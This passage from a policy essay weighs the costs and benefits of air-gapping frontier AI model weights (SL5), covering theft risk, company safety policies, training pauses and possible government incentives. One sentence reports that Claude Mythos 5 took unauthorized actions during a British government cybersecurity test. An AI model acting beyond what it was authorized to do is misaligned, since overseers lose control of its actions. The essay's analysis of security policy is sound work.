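The model also leaves out theft. Gekker and colleagues warn that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and make racing worse. On Amodei's figures, the lead over China is at most about a year, so a theft could not erase much more than that. If a theft would bring a Chinese rival level with a company that is 6 months ahead, a 2.4-month delay for isolation preserves more of the company's lead on average only if it prevents a theft that had more than a 40% chance of happening. For a company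 12 months ahead, the threshold is 20%. The true break-even is probably higher, because a thief with only the weights still lacks the methods and perhaps the chips to build the next model, so the company could pull ahead again.

American companies may hesitate to isolate their AI systems even when doing so would help against China, because they also compete with each other. A company that isolates loses the full 2.4 months relative to its American competitors, while they share the benefit of keeping its model from China.

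A thief also needs to steal from only one company. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights in the next two years. The chance that at least one does is 49%. If one company isolates itself perfectly, that chance falls to 36%. If two have already done so, the third can reduce it from 20% to zero. Each company's sacrifice would reduce the risk most if it isolated last, which gives all of them a reason to wait.

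### What the companies have promised

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, summarizes the companies' published safety policies. The table gives the terms as of late 2025.

| Company | Security or safeguards promised | What triggers a stricter response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own "ASL-3" security standard for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse | More dangerous models, for which it had not yet defined a standard |
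| OpenAI | Security controls for models with "High" capability | "Critical" capability, at which it would halt development until its controls met a higher standard |
| Google | Level 2, 3 or 4 on RAND's scale | Dangerous capabilities, with early-warning tests |
| Meta | "Appropriate" security measures for moderate-risk models | High risk, at which it would not release the model, or critical risk, at which it would stop development |
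| Microsoft | Its ordinary responsible-AI requirements | High or critical risk, which leads to further review and mitigation |
| Amazon | Risk mitigation before public release | A critical capability threshold |
| xAI | Heightened safeguards for scenarios such as terrorism | Scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities |

None of these summaries mentions SL5 or an air gap. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers promise to protect weights from criminal gangs and insiders, which is roughly what SL3 requires. Others have made no public promise about security. OpenAI's and Meta's promises to stop development are formally stronger than a promise to meet any security level, but each company decides for itself when a model has become critical.

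Companies also rewrite these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect in May 2025, and by July 2026 the policy was at version 3.4. Other companies may have changed their terms since late 2025 too.

Anthropic's revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contain the clearest evidence that competition affects security promises. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. In version 3.0, the company argued that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.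 GovAI gives one of RAND's security levels as an example of a protection this argument affects.

This is a weaker promise, for the reason the model predicts. Anthropic adds that falling behind would be bad for safety. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be no safer. But every company can consider itself the careful one, so all of them could use this argument to avoid going first.

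Anthropic has kept other obligations. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, and outside reviews of them. It also has recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Outside reviewers might notice if security fell behind the models, though a critical review would not by itself stop a training run.

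There is much less evidence about the other companies' motives. They may have avoided promising SL5 because they feared falling behind competitors, or because no company could have kept the promise. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach SL5, and some of the hardware it needs still doesn't exist. Competition better explains delays in measures that companies could already adopt, such as stricter limits on who can use the weights.

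Public records contain little about those measures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the US government. Model weight security had the lowest average score, 22.9%, compared with 34.4% for reporting by third parties. A company could score badly because its security was poor or because it kept its security secret, and the researchers acknowledge that publishing every detail could help thieves.

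### The record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. They do report other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

This record is weak evidence that thefts are rare, though it might reassure an executive deciding whether to slow research by 10%. A state that had copied a model would want to keep using it quietly, and the company might never notice or prefer not to tell anyone. If each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 73% chance after three thefts that the public had heard of none.

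Rivals have also had an easier way to copy models, called distillation, in which they train their own models on another model's answers. They often collect these answers through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that overseas laboratories have used distillation extensively to keep pace with American companies, and accuses the Chinese company Zhipu of using it to copy the hacking abilities of leading US models.

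Isolating the weights wouldn't stop distillation while the company still sold the model over the internet. But better defenses against distillation could make isolation more urgent. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, on early evidence, its new methods had cut the amount of data rivals could harvest by around 90 to 99%. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that a rival who can no longer copy a model's answers has more reason to steal its weights, and suspects that this has increased political will to protect them.

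### Preparing now and isolating later

A company could avoid most of the loss by isolating only when its models become valuable enough to need it. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft standard, wants to make this possible. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says it aims to let US companies activate SL5 "within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". In the later draft, Thiergart and colleagues set the limit at six months.

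In the model, waiting to isolate reduces T. A company that isolates for six months at a 10% slowdown loses 0.6 months, a quarter of what it would lose over two years of isolation. Isolating can't undo earlier thefts, but an old model soon loses much of its value. If time horizons double every four months, a model stolen a year ago has an eighth of the current model's horizon. Stolen research methods might stay useful for longer.

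The plan works only if companies begin preparing years earlier, building the rooms and influencing chip design before they know whether they will use the rooms or the chips. A company that hasn't started building can't activate SL5 in six months, even if it has committed to doing so.

The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Its target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Thiergart and colleagues quote Amodei's remark that AI may be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without human help.

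Its forecast deserves some weight because the group works with people who run security at the companies. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. But a group that promotes SL5 has a reason to stress how late it will be, and the forecast has no probability attached. The officers' help shows that the companies are interested in SL5 but doesn't show that they have agreed to pay for it.

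Even a fully prepared company has to decide early enough. At the same four-month doubling time, the time horizon of its best agents would nearly triple during a six-month activation. If the company waited for clear proof that a model needed SL5, it would have to stop training or spend those months developing even stronger models without the protection. Deciding early avoids this, but the company then works at the slower pace for longer, and its executives have to accept a loss before the danger is obvious, when a rival may still be waiting.

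### What companies have already paid for safety

Companies have sometimes accepted delays for safety. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and he thought the decision had "real commercial consequences". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He was describing his own company and gave no figures there.

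Both leading AI companies interrupted training in summer 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August. These pauses are evidence that companies will stop after something has gone wrong, but isolation requires them to slow down as a precaution.

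On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the delay. He said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI said within hours that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

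Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Stopping all research for six weeks would have lost as much work as a 10% slowdown lasting 14 months, but Anthropic delayed only the large training run and continued its other research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

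A 10% slowdown over two years would set a company back about 73 days, or 24 to 36 times the delay the forecasters estimated. The comparison is rough because the forecasters estimated when dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how much ground Anthropic would lose to OpenAI. A company can also lose customers by releasing a product late, even if its research barely slows. Still, accepting a six-week delay in one training run doesn't show that a company would accept two years of isolation.

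Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back even that much. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing Anthropic's original schedule.

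Another of Anthropic's measures may slow the company more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop later ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. A company slowed by 10% would lose that much time in about four and a half months. The waiting period is meant to slow AI self-improvement, and it wouldn't make the weights harder to steal.

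Neither the delay nor the waiting period air-gaps anything. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software components with its own code to make weights harder to steal, which is the closest the company has come to the measures that isolation would require. RAND expected companies to need such work at SL4. Anthropic therefore seems willing to pay for at least one expensive security measure that its rivals may not have matched. The new code can run on connected machines, so the company keeps the convenience it would lose behind an air gap.

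### Whether governments should bear the cost

If competition discourages isolation, a government could require all AI companies to isolate their systems, or compensate those that do. Amodei favors common rules and wants the law to require companies to assess security risks whenever they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model. He also wants auditors to simulate attacks on the companies' defenses. The government could then block models whose abilities had grown without matching improvements in safety and security.

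If the same rule slowed every American company's progress by 10%, none would fall behind another, but all would lose ground to foreign rivals. Over two years, a six-month lead over China would shrink to 3.6 months, unless the rule also prevented a theft that would have erased the lead. Lifland supports the tests and audits but doubts that a domestic slowdown can provide enough time to make AI safe. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

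Governments could also provide help that companies can't buy. Bengio and colleagues note that governments have classified intelligence about threats that AI developers lack. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, and suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The task force also plans to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, which funds advanced technology for the US military. Public research on secure chips could help every company without slowing any of them, but the chips would take years to arrive.

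Government vetting would be harder for companies to accept. Foreign researchers might fail the checks or refuse them, and losing several of its best people could slow a company down more than the network rules would. Officials would also gain power over who may work at the company. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company might reasonably worry about giving the government more influence.

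Faster permits for secure data centers could give companies extra computing power to make up for progress lost to isolation. If better methods still halve the computing power needed about every eight months, a company whose methods were 2.4 months behind a rival's could match it by using about 23% more computing power. A permit that let the company open a large new site early might provide that much. This would cost the government little, and the company would have a reason to build shielded rooms and strong physical defenses from the start.

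But a permit rewards a company for constructing the site, while most of the slowdown comes from working in isolation afterward. A company could get the permit, open the site early and leave the network connected. To prevent this, the government would have to make permission to operate depend on regular inspections, and it might be reluctant to shut down a site worth billions of dollars. Nearby residents could also have less time to object to the noise or the demand for power and water. People who want AI to develop more slowly would object that the extra computing power would cancel the slowdown from isolation.

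Direct subsidies have a similar limit, because public money can pay for guards, walls and spare machines but can't recover the hours researchers spend waiting for approved code. The money would also go to some of the richest companies in the world, which might have paid for the buildings anyway. A government could reduce that waste by paying only the extra cost of SL5 over ordinary security, and only after inspectors had confirmed that the isolated network was in use.
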